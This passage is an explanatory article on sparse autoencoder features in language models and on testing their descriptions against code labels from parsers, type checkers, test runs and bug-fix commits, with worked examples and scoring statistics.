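# Sparse autoencoder features for code: checking them against parsers, type checkers and tests

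## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts, called features, that a person can name. Some features seem to respond to specific aspects of computer code, such as the language (Python rather than Java), a closing bracket, a value of a certain type, or a bug. The evidence for such a description is often only that a person or another language model looked at the examples where the feature is strongest and noticed what they have in common. Code allows a stricter check, because a parser or type checker can determine many facts about a program without anyone's judgement.

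### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. The Python line `return len(items)` might become five tokens: `return`, `len`, `(`, `items` and `)`. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

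In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

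In models of this kind, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at `)` can carry information about `len(items` but not about the next line. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* that in an assignment, the variable's name can come before the expression that determines what the variable is for, so the vector at the name may not contain that information.

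### Superposition

A neuron is a single number inside an MLP. It is the obvious unit to study, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Superposition is a proposed explanation for why a single neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Suppose the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts are present at any one token, the small overlaps between directions rarely cause problems, so the model can represent many more concepts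 than it has neurons. To recover the concepts, one has to find these directions, and there must be more of them than neurons.

Superposition is a hypothesis, and in late 2026 Cammarata challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that the classic polysemantic neurons had more ordinary causes, such as flaws in the architecture of an old image model. It estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A companion piece, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid but partly overstated, and said the 90% is not comparable with the much lower figures reported before. If Goodfire is right, SAEs are less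 necessary than their builders thought, but descriptions would still need checking, because a description of a neuron can be wrong in all the ways that a description of an SAE feature can.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Write x for the activation vector at one token, with n numbers in it. The encoder turns x into a longer list f(x) of M numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

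f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c. The function σ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the M entries is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in the model's activation space. Lieberum and colleagues call these units latents to distinguish them from concepts the model may represent, though much of the literature uses "feature" for both. A property of the code, such as "this token closes a bracket", differs from both because it is true or false of the program regardless of what any model does.

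Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, S penalises having many active features, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. Researchers hope that sparse features will tend to be meaningful, but no term in the loss rewards features for making sense to people.

Early SAEs used the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, and used the sum of the activations for S (the L1 penalty). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with these choices. Suppose the encoder gives a feature the value 2.0 when its concept is present and 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. ReLU leaves the 0.3 unchanged, which produces a false alarm. Lowering the constant b by 0.5 removes the false alarm but also reduces the 2.0 to 1.5. The L1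 penalty shrinks activations in a similar way, because it penalizes their size as well as their presence.

Their remedy, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ at 0.5, JumpReLU changes the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 2.0 unchanged. S is the number of active features (the L0 penalty). This count changes in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so the method estimates one from values close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as the alternatives at equal sparsity, and its features were about as easy to interpret. Another common design, TopK, keeps the k largest values at each token and drops the rest.

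### One token of code, taken apart

Take the final `)` in `return len(items)` and an SAE with 16,384 features. With made-up numbers, the encoder might leave four of them active:

| Feature | Activation | What it seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | 6.1 | Python source code |
| 9077 | 4.8 | a closing bracket that ends a function call |
| 15230 | 2.3 | an expression whose value is an integer |
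| 2951 | 0.9 | nothing that anyone can put into words |

The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d by its activation and adds everything up:

x ≈ c + 6.1 d₄₁₂ + 4.8 d₉₀₇₇ + 2.3 d₁₅₂₃₀ + 0.9 d₂₉₅₁

Real decompositions are longer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active over ten million tokens.

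The approximation (≈) can also be loose. Those SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported similar results for *Llama Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained on Wikipedia text with roughly 30 to 35 features active per token. So if no feature tracks some property of code, the model may still represent that property in the part of its activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

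### Public collections

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use collections that others have released. For GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls Joseph Bloom's residual-stream SAEs the de facto reference. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope followed in 2024 for larger models.

Newer collections include *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, dates that release to December 2025 on its demonstration page, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Qwen-Scope came out in May 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3, whose weights were promised for the following months.

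| Collection | Models | Features per SAE | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small, twelve residual positions | 24,576 | *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | 16 thousand to 1 million | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 or 128 thousand | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |
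| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16 thousand to 1 million | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32 to 128 thousand | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and part of 8B | 16 or 65 thousand (1.7B) | He and colleagues |

Vasson and colleagues ran their study of code on four of these: both Gemma Scopes, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope.

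The text used to train a collection of SAEs probably matters for code. He et al. used educational web pages, while the Qwen Team used the company's own pretraining data. An SAE trained on little code is less likely to learn features for it, so failing to find a "type error" feature, for example, may reflect the SAE's training data more than the model.

### How a feature gets its name

SAE training produces numbered features without names. The simplest way to name one is to run a large amount of text through the model, sort the tokens by how active the feature is on each, and read the top of the list. Templeton and colleagues show a selection from the 20 texts that most strongly activate each feature they discuss. Since nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, a language model usually does it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a version in which the language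 model compares texts where the feature is high with texts where it is low, and proposes the concept that distinguishes them. A model can then mark new texts for that concept, and the name's score is the agreement between those marks and the feature's activations.

In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's description as a hypothesis about its behaviour. They rate the evidence for a name as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if the name predicts activity on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger evidence, they want tests on hard negatives, which are cases that look right but lack the property, and a name that distinguishes the feature from closely related ones.

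The top examples can mislead even a careful reader. Vasson and colleagues looked at a feature in Gemma 3 4B that is named "highest or lowest extremes" on Neuronpedia. It is active in code where a loop replaces the smallest value found so far, and also in an advertisement about finding the lowest air fares. Someone who read only code might call it "variable that keeps the best value so far", because that name would fit every example they saw.

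One name can also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) explains that even an accurate description may fail to identify the feature it came from. Aggregate interpretability scores are also a weak check. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs on models with randomised weights scored similarly to SAEs on trained models in several of the settings tested.

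Features themselves are untidy units:

- Feature splitting: a feature in a small SAE often breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so "closing bracket" might become separate features for calls, lists and conditions.
- Absorption: a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature is active instead, as *DECODE* (2026) describes. A bracket feature with this fault might be silent after `print` for no reason visible in the grammar.
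- Polysemantic features: some SAE features still respond to unrelated things, as neurons do, and no single name fits them.

Training a sparse autoencoder a second time does not produce exactly the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared stable features, which reappear across runs, with unstable ones, and found that automatic descriptions scored better on the stable features. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, against 11.3% for stable ones. This suggests that a code feature best described as a run of characters deserves some extra suspicion.

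### Why test the names on code

For ordinary prose, there is often no independent fact to check a feature's name against. Templeton and colleagues note that it is hard to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text. Earlier work from the same team avoided this problem by using features for things like Arabic script or DNA sequences, which can be identified from the characters themselves. For more abstract features, they relied on the judgement of another model, Claude 3 Opus, which rated how well the text matched the description on a scale from 0 to 3.

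With code, more properties can be checked definitively. In the made-up example above, a parser can determine whether the `)` ends a function call, and a type checker can usually infer that `len(items)` is an integer. Running a program's tests shows whether it gives the expected output on those tests. These tools can process thousands of files and give the same answer each time, including on awkward cases that a reader skimming top examples would not see.

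Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do poorly against simple methods when the concept is known in advance, and are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Any property a parser can check is known in advance, so their argument counts against using an SAE to find brackets. The exact check is still useful because it measures how far to trust the procedure for naming features. People also apply that procedure to features for deception or bias, which no parser can check.

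However, the check covers only code. A parser could confirm that the Gemma feature is active on every loop that tracks a minimum and inactive on every other loop, and the narrow name would pass. Only the feature's activity on text about air fares shows that the name is too narrow, so a test of a code feature needs some ordinary prose among its negative examples.

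## Making labels from a parser, a type checker or a test suite

Checking a feature against code requires labels, which record what a tool determines about a token, a line or a whole program. For example, a label might mark a token as closing a function call or a line as containing a type error. A label's usefulness depends on what the tool can determine.

This Python function is supposed to add up a list of prices:

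```python
def total(prices: list[int]) -> int:
    s = ""
    for price in prices:
        s = s + price
    return s
```

The annotations `list[int]` and `-> int` declare that it takes a list of integers and returns an integer. The mistake is on line 2, where `s` starts as an empty string instead of the number 0. Here are the labels that three of its tokens would get from different sources:

| Token | Lexer | Parser | Type checker | Run on `[3, 5]` | Bug fix |
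|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `""` on line 2 | string | value assigned to `s` | no error | runs | changed to `0` |
| `+` on line 4 | operator | addition | error | fails here | unchanged |
| `s` on line 5 | name | value returned | error | never reached | unchanged |

The bug fix marks the mistake, while the type checker and the test run mark places where its consequences show up. A "bug" feature that matched one column of labels perfectly would therefore do badly on another.

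### Lexers and parsers

A lexer splits a file into the language's own tokens, and a parser reads them, as the *Lexical analysis* chapter of Python's language manual explains. The parser builds a syntax tree with nodes such as "function definition" and "return statement". `total` follows the grammar, so the parser finds no error in it but still gives every token a place in the tree.

Labels from a parser are exact for a fixed grammar, but changing the grammar can change the labels: `print "total"` is valid in Python 2 and a syntax error in Python 3, and two grammars that accept the same programs can build different trees. Fragments of code cause more trouble. In *Bringing Structure to Naturalness*, Pârtachi and Sugiyama (2025) parsed single functions from a public collection. They had to set the parser to expect a method instead of a whole file, and they dropped the snippets that still failed.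 They also dropped all PHP code because its mixture with HTML often produced trees that captured little of the syntax. Filtering like this means that features are tested on code that is easier to parse.

Even "syntax error" can cover errors detected by different components. An older edition of Python's *Lexical analysis* shows a function with four indentation errors. The parser detects three, and the lexer detects the fourth, a line whose indentation matches no earlier level.

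### Type checkers

A type checker works out the type of each value without running the code and reports where the program uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. In `total`, `s` is a string and `price` is an integer, so a checker such as mypy should report errors at the addition and the return. mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* gives the messages for these two kinds of error as "Unsupported operand types for +" and "Incompatible return value type". Line 2 gets no error because a variable may hold an empty string.

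Type-checker labels cover far more mistakes than parser labels do, at least in code that models write. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports on open models writing TypeScript. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were failed type checks.

A type checker applies its own rules exactly, but it only approximates what will happen when the program runs, so it can miss errors. According to mypy's *Common issues and solutions*, mypy by default skips any function that has no annotations. Deleting both annotations from `total` removes the two errors, although the function still fails on the same inputs. Deleting only `list[int]` gives `price` the type Any, which is compatible with everything, so the error at the addition disappears but the one at the return stays. mypy also skips code that it classifies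 as unreachable.

A type checker can also report errors in programs that work. Python allows `n = 1` followed by `n = "x"`, but inside an annotated function mypy reports the second assignment as an error. bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* describes a nine-line program that runs without trouble but that mypy, pyright, pyre, Pyrefly and ty all reject. The program takes a function that picks one of its two arguments at random and fixes the first argument as None in advance. The checkers then require the second argument to be None too, although they accept the same pair of arguments in a direct call.

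### Why no tool finds every bug

Better engineering could fix some of these failures, but no checker can determine, for every program, whether running it ever adds a string to a number. Suppose one could. Take any program P that never does this, and add `"" + 1` after its last line. The new program performs the bad addition if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

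Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Returns the correct total" and "never crashes" are such properties. The theorem does not cover properties of the text, such as whether a bracket closes a call, so it does not limit parsers. It also does not rule out a tool that is right about most programs people actually write.

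Static analysis, which derives facts about a program from its text without running it, has to live with this limit. *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025) gives the example of aliasing, the question of whether two names refer to the same object. Because the question is undecidable in general, analysers over-approximate, meaning that they allow for possibilities that may never occur. (Predicting the missing annotations in partly annotated code is undecidable too, as Lucchetti and Guha (2025) note in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*.)

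Other analysers recognise only certain patterns. Vasson and colleagues wrote rules to label what variables do, such as accumulating a sum, and these rules gave at least one role to about 1.7 million of 3.5 million variables. Variables without a given role served as candidate negatives for it, including any that the rules missed. When a feature is active on one of these negatives, the label may be wrong rather than the feature. People checked 660 variables, but the sample was not designed to estimate the error rate for the whole collection.

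### Tests and bug fixes

Running the code shows what it does, but only for the inputs tried. `total([3, 5])` stops at line 4 with a type error. `total([])` never enters the loop and returns the empty string without an error. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the oracle, the rule that separates good results from bad ones. A test that compares the result with 0 fails. A test that only checks for crashes passes, and so does one that asserts `not total([])`, because Python treats both 0 and the empty string as false.

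So a failed test shows that something is wrong, assuming the test itself is right, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) does not label a function safe just because no attack on it worked, since the search may have used too few inputs, missed part of the code or relied on an unsuitable oracle. A test result also applies to the whole program. The error message gives a line number, but in `total` it gives line 4, and the mistake is on line 2.

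A bug-fix commit, a saved set of changes that repairs a bug, records which lines people changed, so the labels depend on how the programmer chose to fix the bug. For `total`, the obvious fix changes `""` to `0`, which labels line 2 as buggy. Another programmer might replace the whole body with `return sum(prices)`, which would label all four lines of the body as buggy.

Some fixes leave no faulty line to mark. For example, if a C program uses a pointer without checking that it is valid, the usual repair only adds a check. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, found that 5,194 of 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions had fixes that only added code. The usual method marked no line in 4,248 of them and a wrong line in the other 946, often because the new code had changed an old line's indentation. They instead link the added code to an existing statement through a shared variable,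 so that a missing pointer check leads to the line that uses the pointer. This gave a location to 99.3% of the functions that had none. The accuracy of those locations is less certain, because for 27.7% of these functions the best link was only a shared name, and the manual audit of the linking rules is still to come.

### The model has read only part of the file

A parser or type checker reads the whole file, whereas the model's vector at a token reflects only the text so far. At `""` on line 2 of `total`, there is no bug yet, because the next lines could build up a string and end with `return len(s)`, which would be valid. An empty string in a function named `total` that is declared to return an integer might still activate a feature, but that feature would be predicting a bug rather than recognising one.

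The error becomes certain only at the end of line 4. After `s = s + price`, the line could still continue as `s = s + price * "x"`, which is legal because multiplying a string by an integer in Python repeats the string.

Mündler and colleagues make this precise. Let L be the set of valid programs, where "valid" can mean grammatical or well typed. The prefix language of L contains every text that some continuation turns into a valid program:

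Lᵖ = {p : there is a q such that pq is in L}

An error becomes certain at the first token that takes the text out of Lᵖ. In one of the paper's TypeScript examples, the text so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs a string. Adding `.toString()` would fix the type, but continuing with `, 10)` makes the error certain.

Ordinary parsers and type checkers cannot label the point at which an error becomes certain, because they check whole programs and may reject one merely for being unfinished. Mündler and colleagues built a checker that can do this for a large subset of TypeScript, with the aim of stopping models from writing badly typed code. It tracks the declared variables and their types, and searches for operations that would turn the current expression into the type the program needs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes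 the procedure as a loop in which a partial parser and type checker test each candidate token and reject those that leave no way to finish the program. Applying the same test to existing files, token by token, would produce the labels.

An easier remedy is to choose properties that can be determined from the prefix alone, such as the number of open brackets, whether a token is inside a string, or whether a name has appeared before. This rules out properties like "this variable is never used again", which depend on later code.

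### The model's tokens are not the language's tokens

The first line of `total` contains `list[int])`. Python's lexer splits `])` into two tokens, one closing the type and the other closing the parameter list. A language model may have a single token for the pair, in which case the label "closes the parameter list" applies to only half of that token. *TokDrift* (2025) explains that a model's tokens are based on how often strings of characters occur, not on grammar.

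A model token often runs past the end of a punctuation character. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of `def main():`, in which the last three characters can form one token. They sampled 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted how often the right-hand edge of a punctuation character fell inside a model token. In Python it happened 68% of the time with the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and 25% of the time with Gemma's. A bracket feature in Gemma Scope might therefore look cleaner than one in Qwen-Scope only because Gemma's tokens combine brackets with neighbouring characters less often.

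The remedy is to match tokens by character position. Both the tool and the tokenizer can report where each token starts and ends, so a program can label each model token by the syntax it overlaps. Tokens that overlap two kinds of syntax should form a separate group, since either label would describe only part of the token. A few of Python's own tokens have no characters to match. For example, the lexer produces a DEDENT token where an indented block ends, as before `return s` in `total`, so someone has to decide which model token gets that label.

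*TokDrift* also offers a way to test whether tokenization matters. It rewrites programs to change their tokens but not their meaning, for instance by changing the spacing or the capitalisation of names. A feature that tracks the end of a parameter list should still activate when `list[int])` is rewritten as `list[int] )`. If it doesn't, it may have been tracking the combined token `])`.

Tokenization also affects how to cut files into prefixes. If the text is cut after `def main()` and the prefix is then tokenized, the model gets a sequence that was rare in training, where the colon shared a token with the closing parenthesis. Xu and colleagues found that when a cut falls inside a token, models assign the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability it would otherwise get. The activations at such a cut may be just as unusual, so it is safer to tokenize the whole file first and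 cut only between tokens.

### The activation may come later than the label

A type checker typically attaches the error on line 4 to the expression `s + price`, which begins at `s`. The model has not yet processed `+` or `price` at that point, so a feature for the error could be active there only if the model predicted the rest of the expression. Someone who compared activations with labels only at the reported token would conclude that the model has no such feature.

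Vasson and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to measure how much the reading position matters for variable roles. They tested how often a probe scored a variable with the role higher than an edited version without it, where guessing gives 0.5. This rate was 0.495 to 0.594 at the variable's name and 0.790 to 0.915 at the end of the statement.

The remedy is to read the activation at several positions, such as the reported token, the last token of the expression and the end of the line. Each extra position raises the chance that the feature is active at one of them by accident, so the programs without the property need to be read at the same positions. For `total`, that means reading the end of line 4 in both the faulty version and a version that starts with `s = 0`. The choice of the best position has to come from different files than the final test.

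### Type checkers disagree with each other

Python does not check annotations when it runs a program, and *PyTy* (2024) points out that the language leaves type checking to outside tools, whose type systems differ. Posit (2026), a company that makes data-science software, gives an example similar to `total`. A function without annotations turns its argument into a string, and the program then adds 1 to the result. The program fails when it runs, and the checkers Pyrefly, Basedpyright and Zuban report an error, but ty does not.

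There is now a common specification for Python types, with test files that mark where a checker should report an error. Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison* lists how many of the 139 files each checker handled without a single mismatch in early March 2026:

| Checker | Files passed, of 139 |
|---|---|
| pyright | 136 |
| zuban | 134 |
| pyrefly | 122 |
| mypy | 81 |
| ty | 74 |

A team that makes one of the competing checkers compiled this list, and Pyrefly, ty and Zuban were changing quickly at the time. The figures are also a poor guide to how checkers handle everyday code, since some files test features that few programs use. The specification leaves much of type inference open, so the tests do not cover what a checker should do when annotations are missing, as in Posit's example.

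Type checkers also disagree on ordinary repositories. In *Python 3 Types in the Wild*, Wilson (2022) reviews a 2020 study in which Rak-amnouykit and colleagues ran mypy and Google's PyType on public code. Only 15% of 2,678 repositories passed mypy without type errors, and the two tools often reported different errors. Both gave false alarms, so many of the repositories that failed probably worked well enough for their users.

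The simplest remedy is to name the tool and its settings in the label, as in "mypy, with these settings, reports an error here." Anyone can reproduce that result, whereas whether the code "has a type error" may depend on the checker. Researchers can also run several checkers, keep the places where all of them agree, and put the disputed places in a separate group. Agreement does not guarantee a real error, as the nine-line program shows, so claims about run-time failures also require running the code.

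### How noisy the labels from bug fixes are

Bug-fix commits are the noisiest source, because people rarely commit a repair on its own. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had researchers label each line of 3,498 such commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each line, and at least three had to agree on a label. They estimate that only 17% to 32% of changes repaired the bug. Much of the rest was tests and documentation, and within production code files the share was 66% to 87%. Restricting labels to production files therefore removes much of the noise with almost no drawback. Some noise remains, and the labellers disagreed about roughly 11% of lines.

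Collections of security vulnerabilities have the same problem in a worse form. They usually label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) describes how this goes wrong. Devign, one of these collections, identifies security fixes by keywords in commit messages, which also match commits that fix no vulnerability. A genuine fix may add a buffer-size parameter to one faulty function, which forces changes to all its callers, so they are labelled vulnerable too. Other commits include changes unrelated to security.

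Several teams have checked samples of these labels by hand. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) examined 50 functions from each of several collections and judged 24% of the labels correct in data derived from Devign, against 94% in SVEN, a small, manually checked collection. Ouchebara and Dupont cite audits that found 25% of labels correct in BigVul and 60% in DiverseVul. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* found higher accuracy. It checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each collection and found a real vulnerability in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. It also cites an earlier team's estimates of about 54% for BigVul and 80% for Devign.

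Estimates of label accuracy range from 24% to 80% on largely the same data, but the teams measured slightly different things. The highest figures also cover functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right. The teams also differed on whether a function counts as vulnerable because it calls a vulnerable one. Some of the noise arises because "vulnerable function" is less clearly defined than "closing bracket".

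In the largest check so far, Zhang and Chen tested labels by running code instead of reading it. They took all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. AI agents rebuilt the old version of each program, searched for an input that triggered the vulnerability and ran the same input on the repaired version. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0% and left 22.3% undecided; the remaining 1.5% could not be tested. Two reviewers who did not know the agents' verdicts supported at least 90% of the confirmations and corrections they sampled. These verdicts are better evidence than a commit, but they are not a gold standard, because they agreed only moderately with labels that other people had made independently.

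Label noise of this size can make a feature's score too low or too high. If 39% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, a feature that is active on exactly the vulnerable functions would appear to miss 61% of the examples labeled vulnerable. But when Zhang and Chen scored five existing vulnerability detectors against their corrected labels, all five did worse than before on both BigVul and DiverseVul. The old labels could similarly inflate the score of a feature that tracks the kind of code that security patches tend to touch.

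SVEN shows that careful manual checking works, but it has only 1,606 functions. An alternative is to plant the bugs. Changing `s = 0` to `s = ""` in a version of `total`, for example, gives a minimal pair, two programs that differ in one small edit which changes the property under test. The bug's location is then known, and no unrelated changes are mixed in, as they can be in a commit. Herbold and colleagues agree that planted bugs are free of this noise, but question whether they resemble the bugs programmers introduce by accident. A feature that passes on planted bugs therefore still needs a test on real ones, even if their labels are less reliable.

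## Scoring a feature against the labels

Once each token has a label and an activation for every feature, scoring a feature is mostly counting. Deciding what makes a score good is harder, because a search through a whole SAE will almost always find some feature that appears to match the labels.

### The procedure

1. Split the programs into three groups, with each repository entirely in one group. Programmers copy code, and a function that appears in two groups would spoil the final test.
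2. Run the model on whole files, apply the SAE, and record every feature's activation at the labelled positions.
3. On the first group, make a shortlist. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank features by the difference between their average activation on examples with the property and on examples without it.
4. On the second group, choose a threshold for each shortlisted feature and rank the features by their scores. A feature "fires" at a token if its activation is above the threshold.
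5. Score the winner once on the third group, with the threshold fixed.

The simplest threshold is zero, since the SAE already sets most activations to zero. A higher threshold removes weak activations, which usually reduces false alarms but increases missed cases.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, follow much the same steps for English grammar. Their labels are parts of speech from an annotated collection of about 250,000 tokens. They select features using the collection's training portion, then test them on a held-out portion and on simple made-up sentences such as "I see the dog".

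### Precision, recall and F1

Let A be the set of tokens with the label and F the set of tokens where the feature fires. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use these standard definitions:

precision = |A ∩ F| / |F|

recall = |A ∩ F| / |A|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of firings that are right, and recall is the share of labelled tokens that the feature catches. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens carry the label and a feature fires on 150 tokens, 60 of them rightly:

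| | Label | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Feature silent | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 60/150 = 0.40, recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.48. Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, is 98.7%, but a detector that never fires would get 99%.

Interpretability researchers often call precision "specificity" (the property is present when the feature fires) and recall "sensitivity" (the feature fires when the property is present). In statistics, specificity instead means the share of unlabelled tokens on which the detector does not fire. Here that is 9,810/9,900, or 99.1%, even though the feature is wrong most of the times it fires.

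A feature's top examples give some idea of its specificity but not its sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests sensitivity by generating new texts similar to those that activate a feature and checking whether it fires on them. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. This test is much easier for code because a parser can list every case the feature should catch.

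### What a useless detector scores

A detector that fires on every token has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the base rate p, the share of tokens that carry the label. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

| Base rate p | F1 of a detector that always fires |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 |

If a fraction p of tokens carry the label, a detector that fires at random on a fraction q of tokens has an expected F1 of about 2pq/(p + q). This grows with q, so a detector with no information scores best by always firing. An F1 of 0.48 is far above the always-firing baseline when 1% of tokens carry the label, but barely above it when 30% do. Published F1 scores for bug features need to be compared with this baseline too, because they often come from collections where a large share of the programs are buggy.

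The base rate also affects precision. The feature from the worked example fires on 60% of labelled tokens and 0.9% of the others. On a test set where half the tokens carry the label, its precision rises from 0.40 to 0.99 and its F1 from 0.48 to 0.75. Researchers often balance their test sets like this, and the resulting precision is a poor guide to how the feature would do on ordinary files.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the label has a higher activation than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the base rate or on a threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does a feature that always fires with the same strength. In the worked example, with a threshold of zero, AUROC is about 0.80 however the activations are distributed among the 150 firings, because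 most comparisons involve at least one token where the feature does not fire. So a feature can have a fairly high AUROC even when 60% of its firings are wrong. For rare properties, it is best to also report precision and recall at the base rate of real code.

### The cost of searching

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. With one SAE of 16,384 features per layer, a search covers 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 candidates. Suppose a feature passes if its p-value is below 0.001, a threshold that a feature unrelated to the property would meet about once in a thousand tries. About 426 candidates would then pass even if none were related to the property.

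When many features are scored, the best can look accurate by chance. Suppose half of 100 programs are buggy, and each feature fires at random on each program with a probability of one half. A typical feature would classify about 50 programs correctly, but the best of 425,984 would get about 73 right. On 100 new programs, that same feature would be back to about 50.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of candidate features. With 425,984 candidates, keeping the chance of even one false positive below 5% means requiring a p-value below 0.05/425,984, or about 0.0000001, for each feature. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass, which suits a search for all features related to a property.

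Both corrections need valid p-values, and the usual formulas treat tokens as independent. Tokens from one file share an author, a style and a subject, so 10,000 tokens from 20 files carry much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated ones. A permutation test avoids the problem. For labels on whole programs, shuffle the labels among the programs, repeat the entire search, and note the best score. After a thousand shuffles, the real winner should beat at least 95% of these best scores. (For labels on tokens, one can slide each file's labels along by a random distance instead, which keeps their spacing.)

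The simplest protection is to score the winning feature on the third group of programs. Only one candidate remains by then, so the score needs no correction and isn't inflated by the luck that helped the feature win. This works only if nobody tries the runner-up on the same programs after a disappointing result.

### Can the text alone explain the score?

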